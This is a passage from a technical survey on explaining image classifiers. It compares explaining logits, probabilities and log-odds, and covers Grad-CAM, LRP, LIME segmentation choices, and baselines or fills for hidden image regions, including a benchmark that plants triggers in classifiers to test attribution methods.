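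When a question concerns two particular classes, the natural output to explain is the difference between their logits, z_c − z_k. This difference equals log(p_c/p_k), so any common shift cancels and the other classes have no influence. To turn one handwritten digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, Shrikumar and colleagues subtracted each pixel's score for "3" from its score for "8" and erased the pixels with the largest positive differences, up to 20% of the image. They then measured the change in the log-odds between the two classes.

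The difference between two logits is also a common way to compare two words that a language model could produce. Its drawback is that the scores depend on which alternative is used for the comparison. For example, whiskers may count strongly for "tiger cat" against "boxer" but hardly at all against "Egyptian cat".

The log-probability and the log-odds compare the target with all its rivals at once. Their gradients are:

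d(log p_c)/dx = Σ_{k≠c} p_k · ( dz_c/dx − dz_k/dx )

d(log-odds)/dx = Σ_{k≠c} [ p_k/(1 − p_c) ] · ( dz_c/dx − dz_k/dx )

The weights in the first formula add up to 1 − p_c, so the gradient of the log-probability still vanishes when the model is confident. *GAUGE* (2026), a method for classifying inputs that combine several types of data, uses the predicted class's logit for this reason, but the logit alone does not compare that class with its rivals. The log-odds make this comparison without shrinking the gradient, because the weights in the second formula always add up to one. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the same relationship to trace a language model's answers to its training documents.

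The table compares the six outputs on the two examples, with only two classes in the second:

| Explained output | Part raises every logit by 2 | Part raises target by 1, rival by 3 | Gradient vanishes as p_c nears 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | +2 | +1 | No |
| Probability | 0 | −0.38 | Yes |
| Log-probability | 0 | −1.43 | Yes |
| Logit minus mean over classes | 0 | −1 | No |
| Difference between two logits | 0 | −2 | No |
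| Log-odds | 0 | −2 | No |

At a single input, the gradients of the probability, the log-probability and the log-odds differ only by factors of p_c and 1 − p_c. These factors are the same for every pixel, so the three saliency maps look alike once software has rescaled them for display. This explains why Lerma and Lucas, in preliminary tests, could barely see a difference between probability and log-probability maps made with Grad-CAM, a gradient-based version of class activation maps. The maps did differ for RSI Grad-CAM, which combines gradients from a series of inputs, because p_c changes along the series.

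The choice among the three outputs also matters for methods that remove whole parts, because a probability near one changes little even when the logits change a lot. For this reason, *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) applies KernelSHAP to the log-odds of the predicted class.

### Log-odds for relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the value of an output neuron among the neurons that feed into it, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, without using the gradient formulas directly. An ordinary classifier has a neuron for each logit but none for the log-odds. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes how to add two layers that compute the log-odds.

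The first layer computes the target's lead over each rival, z_c − z_k. The second layer combines the leads:

log( p_c/(1 − p_c) ) = −log Σ_{k≠c} exp( −(z_c − z_k) )

The right-hand side is a soft minimum of the leads, so it is close to the smallest lead when one rival is much stronger than the rest. For example, if the target's logit is 5 and its rivals' logits are 4 and 0, the leads are 1 and 5, and the log-odds are 0.98. The explanation therefore mainly reflects what separates the target from its strongest rival.

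Samek and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a passenger car and a locomotive. When LRP starts from the logit of "passenger car", both vehicles contribute positively. When it starts from the log-odds, the locomotive's contribution becomes negative, because the locomotive is evidence for the class "locomotive" and so lowers the probability of "passenger car".

### A dog and a cat in one picture

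Photographs of two animals show the same effect in heatmaps. Grad-CAM weights each activation map A^i by the average gradient of the explained output y with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive values:

heatmap = max( 0, Σ_i average(∂y/∂A^i) · A^i )

Its inventors used logits, but Lerma and Lucas found implementations that use probabilities. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves how the two kinds of heatmap are related. If E_k is the logit heatmap of class k before the negative values are dropped, the probability heatmap of class c is:

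p_c · Σ_{k≠c} p_k · ( E_c − E_k )

This is the gradient formula again, with heatmaps in place of gradients. In Cai's example, ResNet-18 classifies a picture of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. The logit heatmap for "tiger cat" wrongly highlights the boxer as well. The probability heatmap does not, because it subtracts the heatmap for "boxer".

Another of Cai's pictures shows the opposite failure. ResNet-18 assigns "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit heatmap highlights the animal, but the probability heatmap does not. In exact arithmetic, rescaling the probability heatmap would undo the shrinkage. But in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use, 1 − 10⁻¹⁵ rounds to 1, so 1 − p_c becomes zero.

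Cai proposes explaining the sum of the logit and the log-probability, z_c + log p_c. The heatmap for this sum highlights the right animal in both pictures. But adding the logit makes the explanation depend on the common shift again, so two networks with identical predictions can receive different heatmaps.

*Score-CAM* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) weights activation maps without using gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the image and uses it as a mask, so that only the regions where the map is active remain visible. It then runs the network on each masked image and uses the target class's score as the weight of that map. The heatmap is the weighted sum of the maps.

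For a photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat that the network classifies as a dog, the dog's heatmap is correct whether the weights are logits or probabilities. The cat's heatmap covers both animals if the weights are logits, but only the cat if they are probabilities. Using probabilities can work even when the class being explained has a low probability. In a similar picture, Score-CAM located the cat even though the network gave "tiger cat" a probability of only 0.2%, against 49.6% for "bull mastiff".

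This evidence consists of a few pictures, and the published algorithm does not quite match the explanation in the text. The algorithm takes the target's logit for each masked image and applies a softmax across the activation maps, not across the classes. This makes the weights add up to one but does not compare the cat with the dog. Comparing the classes requires applying the softmax to the network's output for each masked image.

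### A benchmark with a planted cause

With natural photographs, nobody knows for certain which pixels caused a prediction. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, therefore planted a cause. They added a trigger pattern, such as a faint watermark, to some of the training images and changed the labels of those images to one target class. Networks trained on this data learned to predict the target class whenever the trigger was present, but still classified clean images almost as well as before:

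| Dataset | Accuracy on clean images, ordinary network | Accuracy on clean images, network with trigger | Images with trigger assigned to the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 94.3% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB (43 types of traffic sign) | 97.3% | 97.0% | 100% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 72.4% | 71.7% | 99.8% |

An attribution method then explains the target class for an image with the trigger. The benchmark replaces the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels of the clean image. If the method has found the trigger, the network should stop predicting the target class, so a lower "attack success rate" indicates a better attribution. A second measure, trigger recall, is the share of the trigger's pixels among the highest-scoring ones.

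Yang and colleagues compared explanations of logits and probabilities for nine methods in three families. The two methods based on class activation maps, Grad-CAM and FullGrad, generally did better with probabilities. The four methods that integrate gradients along a path, including Integrated Gradients, did better with logits. The three methods that use gradients at or near the input had mixed results on the attack success rate, but located the trigger better with logits. These preferences were the same whether the researchers used logits or probabilities to measure the effect of replacing pixels, so a match between the explained output and the unit of the test does not fully explain them. The differences shrank as the number of classes increased.

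For FullGrad and the path methods, a contrastive output, which compares the target class with other classes, performed about as well as the output chosen for each family. This suggests that someone who wants a class comparison can use one without losing much accuracy in finding the trigger.

Lerma and Lucas give the opposite advice for two of the families. They recommend logits for Grad-CAM, because its gradients can vanish, and probabilities for path methods, which are less prone to this. Sarpong and Commey agree that integration reduces saturation if the path has enough steps. But Lerma and Lucas rely mainly on mathematical arguments, and vanishing gradients do not affect every image. When the gradient is small but still computable, rescaling restores the heatmap, and Grad-CAM can benefit from the comparison with rival classes.

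Experiments on path methods also give conflicting results. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a path method that explains probabilities. Switching it to logits lowered its score by an average of 0.129 on DiffID, a test that replaces pixels and measures the effect on the prediction. The score fell in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers. The backdoor benchmark is weaker evidence on this point than its design suggests, because the path methods explained logits according to its main text but probabilities according to its appendix. The two tests also differ in what they measure, since the backdoor benchmark checks whether a method finds a planted pattern, while DiffID depends on whatever the network uses in ordinary images.

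## Photographs and scanned documents divided into segments

LIME and similar methods usually explain an image classifier by scoring superpixels, because a 299 by 299 photograph has 89,401 pixels, too many to score separately. Changing a single pixel is also unlikely to affect the prediction much, because the content of an image lies mostly in the relationships between many pixels (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024, *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*).

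### Grouping similar pixels

Superpixels reduce an image from thousands of pixels to a few hundred parts while preserving the important object boundaries, according to *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025). A widely used algorithm for making them is SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering). It places k centres on an even grid and assigns each pixel to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average colour and position of its pixels, and repeats the last two steps until the centres settle. "Nearest" combines colour and position:

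D = √( d_c² + m² · (d_s/S)² )

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance within the image, and S is the initial spacing of the centres. The user chooses m. A high m produces compact segments of similar size, and a low m lets segments follow colour edges. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels divided into 49 segments, S is 32 pixels.

By default, LIME uses a different algorithm, Quickshift. It links each pixel to a nearby one in a denser region of the same space of colours and positions, and each cluster of linked pixels becomes a segment. The user cannot set the number of segments directly. Garreau and Mardaoui obtained about 60 per photograph on average in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (2021).

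### From an on/off vector to an image

For images, each entry of LIME's on/off vector z stands for one segment. A pixel u in segment j then has the value:

x_u(z) = z_j · x_u + (1 − z_j) · x′_u

The original image is x, and x′ is a replacement image that supplies the values for hidden pixels. Suppose x has four grey pixels with brightness 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two form one segment, the last two form another, and x′ is entirely black (0). The vector (1, 0) keeps the first segment and hides the second, which produces the image (0.9, 0.7, 0, 0).

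The standard software creates 1,000 such images, in which each segment is visible with a probability of one half, and fits a linear model to them. The user usually sees the five segments with the largest positive coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated LIME on a photograph of a dog with a guitar. Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" a probability of 0.32, "acoustic guitar" 0.24 and "Labrador" 0.21. They explained each probability separately, using the same set of superpixels and keeping ten for each explanation. The guitar was acoustic, but the explanation for "electric guitar" highlighted the fretboard, which made the network's mistake look reasonable. The explanation cannot show whether the network responded to the fretboard's shape, colour or strings, because LIME hides or shows all of these together.

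### What a segment's score adds up

Garreau and Mardaoui worked out what LIME's coefficients become when the number of altered images is large. For a linear model, f(x) = Σ_u λ_u · x_u, the coefficient of segment j is:

b_j = Σ_{u in segment j} λ_u · (x_u − x′_u)

Each pixel contributes its coefficient in the model times the difference between its value and the replacement value, and the segment's score is the sum of these contributions. LIME's weights for the altered images do not affect the score. In the four-pixel example, let the model's coefficients be 2, 1, 3 and −1. The first segment scores 2 · 0.9 + 1 · 0.7 = 2.5, and the second scores 3 · 0.2 − 1 · 0.4 = 0.2. If the replacement is each segment's mean colour, which is LIME's default, the scores are 0.1 and −0.4.

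A neural network is not linear, but a smooth one can be approximated by a linear function. Garreau and Mardaoui built this approximation from the gradient at each pixel, averaged along the straight line from x′ to x. Putting the averaged gradients in place of the coefficients λ_u gives:

b_j ≈ Σ_{u in segment j} (x_u − x′_u) · (average gradient at u)

Each term in the sum is one pixel's Integrated Gradients score with x′ as the baseline, so LIME's score for a segment should be close to the sum of its pixels' Integrated Gradients scores.

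To test this, they compared the five highest-scoring segments under the two methods and divided the number of shared segments by the number that appeared in either list. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, but only 0.43 for MobileNetV2 and 0.35 for InceptionV3, which are much deeper. An overlap of 0.35 corresponds to two or three shared segments out of five, while choosing segments at random would give about 0.05.

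Because a segment's score is the sum of its pixels' contributions, a large segment can outrank a small one just by containing more pixels, even if each of them matters less. Opposite effects also cancel within a segment. The second segment in the example scores only 0.2 because its pixels contribute 0.6 and −0.4, and a user who saw only the total would think that this part of the image hardly mattered.

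Boundaries matter more when the model needs several pixels at once. Garreau and Mardaoui analysed a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is bright, and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies within one segment, that segment scores 1 and all others score 0. If the shape extends over p segments, and LIME weights the altered images almost equally, each of the p segments scores about 1/2^(p−1). The Shapley value would give each of them 1/p:

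| Segments containing part of the shape | LIME score of each | Sum of LIME scores | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.20 |

A segment boundary that cuts off a single pixel of the shape halves the score. A segmentation algorithm that breaks an object into many pieces can therefore make the object look unimportant under LIME, even if the classifier depends on it completely.

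### An early comparison on blood cells

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, tested how much the segmentation algorithm matters in practice. They trained a network to recognise cells infected with malaria and explained its predictions for 85 infected cells that it had classified correctly. For each cell, they compared the segment that LIME ranked highest with an area that a person had marked as the sign of infection. An overlap of 1 would be a perfect match:

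| Segmentation algorithm | Mean overlap |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 |
| SLIC | 0.96 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.98 |

Tuning Quickshift improved the result by more than switching from tuned Quickshift to any other algorithm did. But Schallner and colleagues chose the settings that maximised the overlap, so the scores are probably higher than they would be on new images. The overlap also measures agreement with a person, and a network can classify a cell correctly using parts of the image that a person would not mark. Schallner and colleagues did not expect the ranking to hold everywhere. They thought Compact-Watershed might do worse on large, irregular features because it makes small, even segments.

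### Superpixels and text boxes on scanned pages

Scanned documents are a harder case for superpixels, because a page is organised into lines, columns and tables, and similar colour is a poor guide to what belongs together. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, studied this on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, on the 320,000 training pages, then used LIME to explain its class probabilities for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confused.

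Telnoff and colleagues varied only the segments and kept the network, the fitting method and the black fill for hidden segments the same. They compared Quickshift and SLIC with boxes around text, obtained from optical character recognition (OCR) software, and with a plain grid of 16 rectangles. They also combined the text boxes with grids of different sizes that covered the rest of the page.

They measured rank agreement by running LIME repeatedly on the same page and correlating the segment rankings, so 1 means every run produced the same order. R² measures how well the linear function fits the network's outputs. The last column below is the insertion score minus the deletion score. Pihlgren and Främling use such a difference because insertion or deletion alone can rank explanations differently depending on the fill.

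| Segments | Rank agreement | R² | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4×4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
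| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

With Quickshift segments, LIME's ranking contains almost no information about which pieces matter. The network's confidence stays near zero on most partly hidden pages, whether the visible pieces are the ones LIME ranked highest or lowest. The deletion score is therefore low, which would look good on its own because it means the probability falls quickly, but the insertion score is almost as low.

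Text boxes have the best insertion and deletion scores, but they leave the rest of the page without an attribution. When Telnoff and colleagues added the background as a single extra segment, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179, although the linear function fitted slightly better. The segment's size may explain the drop. Blacking out the background changes most of the page at once, so LIME may rank it first, and the insertion test then restores a large empty area before any text. Text boxes therefore score well partly because the background is left out of the ranking.

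### Fewer parts or better parts

Text boxes differ from superpixels in both number and shape, and the grids help separate the two effects. The 4×4 grid ignores the page layout, yet it has the highest rank agreement. When Telnoff and colleagues kept the text boxes intact but divided the rest of the page more finely, agreement fell from 0.843 to 0.615, well below SLIC. The stability of the explanations seems to depend mainly on having few segments.

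One would expect this from a regression, because each additional segment adds a coefficient that LIME must estimate from the same number of altered images. In Garreau and Mardaoui's theorem, the number of images that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the seventh power of the number of segments, so doubling the segments multiplies it by 128. This is a cautious upper bound, and far fewer images can be enough in practice. Pihlgren and Främling used about 49 segments per photograph and found that LIME's insertion-minus-deletion score rose from 6.8% with 50 random samples to 24.1% with 400, but only to 25.8% with several thousand.

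The shape of the segments itself affects whether LIME finds the parts that matter. Measured by insertion minus deletion, switching from SLIC to the 4×4 grid gives about 40% of the improvement that switching to text boxes gives. The remaining 60% may come from keeping each piece of text whole, although leaving out the background also contributes. It cannot come from greater stability, because the text boxes are slightly less stable than the grid.

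Two studies of photographs controlled the number of segments. Pihlgren and Främling compared a 7×7 grid with SLIC set to 49 segments, on 1,000 images and three networks. LIME's average score was 15.0% with the grid and 17.4% with SLIC. With SLIC segments, replacing LIME's calculation with KernelSHAP's changed the average score by only 0.1 percentage points. Blending the attribution scores of neighbouring segments near their borders raised the average score from 17.4% to 18.2%.

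In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) replaced superpixels with segments from Segment Anything, a model trained to outline objects. They adjusted the other segmentation algorithms to produce a similar number of segments, about 21 per image. Hiding the segments that LIME highlighted changed the network's prediction for 72 of 100 images with Segment Anything and for 39 with SLIC. But the scores varied about equally between repeated runs, with average standard deviations of 0.010 and 0.011. This fits the grid results, since better segments improved what LIME found without making its scores much more stable.

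The size of the advantage depends on the network and on how finely the objects are divided. The same test on ConvNeXt, another image classifier, gave 67 images against 64. When Knab and colleagues split the most important objects into their parts, the original network's result fell from 72 to 45. Much of the gain apparently came from hiding whole objects at once.

### Identification codes hidden in the margins

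The choice of segments can also determine whether a user discovers that a model relies on the wrong thing. The pages in the RVL-CDIP dataset come from lawsuits against tobacco companies, and many carry an identification code from the legal archive. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found these codes on 92% of the pages. A classifier that received only features of the codes was right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing at random among the 16 categories.

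Networks trained on these pages use the codes. Larson and Leach's ResNet-50 fell from 90.9% to 87.7% accuracy when they erased the codes from the test pages. A version trained without codes reached 90.2% on the same pages, so the page's other content can replace most of what the codes provide. Accuracy fell most on pages with wrong, mixed or unclear labels, where the codes helped image models reproduce a label that the content did not support.

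Telnoff and colleagues checked whether LIME would reveal this reliance on 60 documents. With text boxes as segments, the code scored highest in 15 of them. With SLIC segments, the code's region was among the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71, so a user who looked only at the highlighted segments would not have noticed the code.

They attribute the difference to SLIC merging the small code with the background around it. The linear result suggests that merging alone does not lower a score, because the merged segment receives the sum of both contributions, and this sum is lower only if the background contributes in the opposite direction. Splitting the code is another possible cause. In one of their examples, SLIC spread the code over several segments. If the network needs the whole code, each additional split roughly halves the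 score of each piece.

The 15 documents are those in which text boxes had already put the code first, so the comparison does not show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. A code can also rank first, contributing more than any other text box, on a page that the network would still classify correctly without it. This could explain why codes ranked first in a quarter of the documents, even though erasing them lowered the accuracy of Larson and Leach's network by only about 3 points.

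### Automatic, semantic and hand-drawn segments

People generally prefer segments that match objects. Knab and colleagues asked 87 participants to rate explanations of 20 images from 1 to 5. Explanations based on Segment Anything averaged 4.16, compared with 3.25 for the best conventional algorithm. These ratings are better evidence of readability than of accuracy, because participants judged how well each picture explained the predicted class, and a neatly outlined dog looks like a good explanation for "dog" even if the network used the grass.

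Segmenting by object can also fail completely. In a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything treated the entire image as one segment, so LIME had nothing to compare. SLIC needs only differences in colour and position, so it still divided the picture, and LIME could produce an explanation.

The tool LIMEcraft (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets the user draw the segments or upload a prepared outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. It then divides the areas inside and outside the outline into as many superpixels as the user requests. The user can also change the colour, shape or position of the selected area and see how this affects the prediction, which addresses the question that the guitar explanation left open.

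Hand-drawn segments are useful when an object is partly covered or has blurred edges. They also stay the same when the image becomes noisy. Hryniewska and colleagues added noise to ten images of handwritten digits and found that LIMEcraft's explanations changed less than LIME's when the noise was strong. Some of this stability follows from keeping the outline fixed. In a study with 20 people, LIMEcraft received better ratings than LIME on every question, but participants disagreed about whether editing the images made it easier to find a model's weaknesses.

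The main risk, which Hryniewska and colleagues acknowledge, is that people mark only what they expect to matter. Someone outlining an invoice would probably select the table and the total, and leave the archive code in the surrounding area. OCR software puts a box around the code because it is text, but not around ruled lines, logos or empty margins, so these need their own segments if the user suspects that the network relies on them.

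Automatic segments that cover the whole image are therefore safer when the user is looking for unexpected behaviour. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed 27 people its predictions, first alone and then with LIME explanations based on superpixels. Before seeing the explanations, 12 people mentioned snow as a feature the classifier might be using. Afterwards, 25 did, and the number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

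Knab and colleagues score large segments first and then divide only the most important ones, to show both whole objects and finer detail. In an image of a cross between a horse and a zebra that the network classified as a zebra, the first step highlighted the whole animal and the second highlighted its striped areas. This keeps the number of segments low, but it can miss a small feature inside a large segment. If other pixels in that segment cancel the feature's effect, the segment gets a low score and LIME never divides it.

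## Image regions hidden with black, grey, blur or generated content

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, took a photograph that an image classifier labels "Eskimo dog" with 83% probability and hid every segment except one. Filling each hidden segment with its own mean colour, LIME's default, lowered the probability only to 77%. Filling the hidden segments with black lowered it to 9%.

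The mean-colour fill removes the texture inside each segment but keeps the rough distribution of colours. It also keeps much of the dog's outline, because segment borders tend to follow the edges of objects and neighbouring segments have different mean colours. The black fill also removes the colours and the borders between hidden segments, so the only border left is the one around the single visible segment.

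This changes the total to be explained. If the visible segment counts as always present, the Shapley values of the hidden segments add up to 0.06 when those segments are filled with the mean colour and 0.74 when they are filled with black. A user who saw only the mean-colour explanation might think that hardly any part of the dog mattered.

Sokol and Flach compared eight ways of filling hidden segments in 100 ImageNet photographs, using the Inception v3 network and dividing each image into 5 to 40 segments. The fills were six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment and the segment's mean colour. The mean colour changed the predicted probability least, and its effect weakened as the segments became smaller, because a small segment is often already close to its mean colour throughout. The other seven fills had similar average effects. Sokol and Flach therefore advise against the mean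 colour. But a large drop in probability does not prove that a fill has only removed information, since the fill itself may also affect the prediction.

### Why a black baseline gives black pixels no credit

In Integrated Gradients, the fill is the baseline x′, and a pixel's score is the difference xᵢ − x′ᵢ multiplied by the average gradient along the path from the baseline to the image. A pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline therefore scores zero, however strongly the network responds to it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) gives the example of a killer whale, whose black skin gets no credit for the prediction "killer whale" when the baseline is black.

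A model with two pixels shows how the credit moves. Let brightness run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the whale score be f = (1 − x₁) + x₂, so that the model looks for a dark first pixel and a bright second one. The input is (0, 1), where f is 2:

| Baseline | f at the baseline | Score of the black pixel | Score of the white pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
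| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opposite of the input (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows satisfy completeness, so checking the sum would not show that the attribution computed with a black baseline leaves out half of what the model responds to.

Like Integrated Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values give a black segment zero attribution when the baseline is black, because painting the segment black leaves the image unchanged. This is partly reasonable because, as Sturmfels and colleagues note, a baseline is supposed to represent absence, and an absent feature should get no credit. But zero can be a meaningful value. If a medical record listed a blood sugar level of 0, which would be fatal, a method with a baseline of zeros would give that value no credit for a prediction of high risk.

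### Blur, noise and other images

The last row of the table is what Sturmfels and colleagues call the maximum distance baseline, which replaces each pixel with the possible value farthest from its own. Every pixel differs from this baseline, but the baseline is roughly a negative of the picture, so it contains much of the original information and represents absence poorly.

Blurring hides a region by removing its fine detail. The middle of a large uniform area looks the same after blurring, so the whale's smooth black back would again score close to zero, while edges and textures would score highly. Blur can also remove too little. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) took 2,000 correctly classified photographs and blurred the whole of each photograph, using a common setting. The right class still had an average probability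 of 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among the 1,000 classes.

In a random noise image, every pixel value is equally likely and independent of its neighbours. Some pixels in a single noise image match the original by chance, and those pixels get no credit, which makes the heatmap speckled. Averaging over many noise images removes the speckles, but the network still has to process inputs unlike the photographs it was trained on.

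Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses randomly chosen training images as baselines:

EGᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x′ + α(x − x′) ]

The average is taken over training images x′ and positions α on the path from the training image (α = 0) to the input (α = 1). Absence then means that the pixel could have had its value from another photograph. Every training image that is brighter at a black pixel's position contributes to that pixel's score. The scores add up to the explained output minus its average over the training images. The method needs more samples to reach this sum accurately than a method that uses a single baseline.

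Sturmfels and colleagues demonstrated expected gradients on handwritten digits with a planted clue. They set the brightness of the top left corner to 255 · y/9, where y is the digit, and trained a network that was more than 99% accurate. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing the corner from the test images confirmed that the network relied on it. With a black baseline, the corner could not receive any credit in an image of a 0, because the clue for that digit is also black.

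Although each training image is realistic, the images on the path between it and the input look like unrealistic double exposures. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) also criticises expected gradients for often giving too much weight to irrelevant background.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines on 1,000 photographs by removing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how fast the logit of the correct class fell. Training images and uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them, which suggests that a baseline scores better when it resembles the fill used in the test. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

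### Filling a region from its surroundings

None of these fills uses the rest of the image to estimate what the hidden part might contain. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one that does, by extending a 2008 method of Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. The 2008 method averages the prediction over possible values of a feature, and the extension draws those values conditionally on nearby pixels. This approximates conditional removal by assuming that a pixel depends mainly on its close neighbours, and in the same way everywhere in the image.

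One method slides a square of 10 by 10 pixels across the image. At each position, it draws ten replacements for the square from a normal distribution, conditioned on the other pixels in a surrounding square of 14 by 14. It averages the class probability over the ten altered images and scores the square by its weight of evidence, which is the difference in log-odds between the original probability and this average. Each pixel receives the mean score of all the squares that contained it.

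Under conditional replacement, which fills a region based on its surroundings, the region scores highly only if the classifier responds to it and it is hard to predict from those surroundings. In pictures of an ostrich and a saxophone, replacing squares with squares from the same position in other photographs gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. Conditional replacement concentrated the scores more closely on the object. The evidence is limited to example images, and Zintgraf and colleagues had no independent record of which pixels the network used.

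The method is also slow. A 10 by 10 square fits into a 224 by 224 image in 46,225 positions, so drawing ten samples for each position requires more than 460,000 runs of the network. One explanation took 20 to 70 minutes, depending on the network.

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the normal distribution with an inpainter, a neural network trained to complete pictures with missing areas. An inpainter can use the whole visible image to continue a meadow or a brick wall behind a removed object. To test how well it removes objects, they covered the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and asked a classifier for the species:

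| Fill over the bird | Images still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainting | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

The bird's shape remains visible after blurring, greying or adding noise, but not after successful inpainting. Noise still has the lowest figure, perhaps because it disrupts the classifier as well as hiding the bird. Some of the remaining correct answers may also come from the background, since certain species live in certain places.

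A classifier gave a photograph of a freight car a probability of 0.832 for "freight car". Covering part of the car with a grey patch lowered the probability to 0.391, and greying out segments of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. An explanation based on these numbers would give the background more credit than the covered part of the car.

Agarwal and Nguyen used LIME to make 100,000 images from 200 photographs by covering segments with grey. The classifier assigned about 20.5% of these images to three classes: jigsaw puzzle, maze and hen-of-the-wood, a mushroom. For many photographs, the probability of the original class was near zero whichever segments were hidden. LIME was then fitting its linear model to probabilities that barely varied, and its heatmap changed with the random seed.

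Inpainting made the heatmaps more consistent between seeds. In a picture of a white dog, the probability stayed high for most of the inpainted images and dropped when the dog's eye was missing, so LIME repeatedly highlighted the eye. The gains in accuracy were smaller. LIME's heatmap failed to locate the object in 26.6% of images, down from 28.1%, and its deletion score improved from 0.136 to 0.117. Grey gave more stable heatmaps than inpainting for some images, mostly of birds and medium-sized objects.

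### How black patches skew a classifier

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) directly studied the classifier's reaction to the fill, which they call missingness bias. They divided ImageNet photographs into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and blacked out increasing numbers of them before passing the images to ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Once a quarter of the image was black, most of the network's new predictions had little to do with the original class. With half of each image removed at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

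The network changed its predictions quickly even when the least important patches were hidden first, so the loss of useful content cannot be the main cause of these changes. Replacing black with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise the contents of fully blurred images.

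A convolutional network slides small filters over a complete grid of pixels, so even hidden pixels need some value. A vision transformer first turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its later layers can process a set of tokens of any size, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens of hidden patches and left the positions of the others unchanged. The transformer's prediction usually stayed the same or changed to a related class, and predictions did not become concentrated in a few classes.

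They then measured the effect on LIME with eight fill colours, made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or the maximum. For every pair of colours, they compared the highest-ranked patches in the two explanations of the same prediction. For ResNet-50, the explanations agreed only slightly more than random rankings would. Sokol and Flach had found that fixed colours lower the predicted probability by similar amounts on average, but evidently they can still produce different rankings for a given image.

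With deleted tokens, the transformer's explanations agreed perfectly, but only because the procedure involves no colour. The agreement therefore isn't evidence that the explanations are correct. In a more informative test, Jain and colleagues removed the highest-ranked patches and counted how often the prediction changed. The transformer's predictions changed more often when patches were ranked by its own LIME explanations than when they were ranked at random or by explanations made for other networks. For ResNet-50, removing patches in random order changed about as many predictions as following LIME's ranking. That could mean LIME had found nothing, or that the black patches changed the predictions regardless of what they covered.

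Training ResNet-50 on images with half of the patches blacked out reduced the bias, and LIME then did better than random rankings. But this training produces a different network, and its explanations may not apply to the original one.

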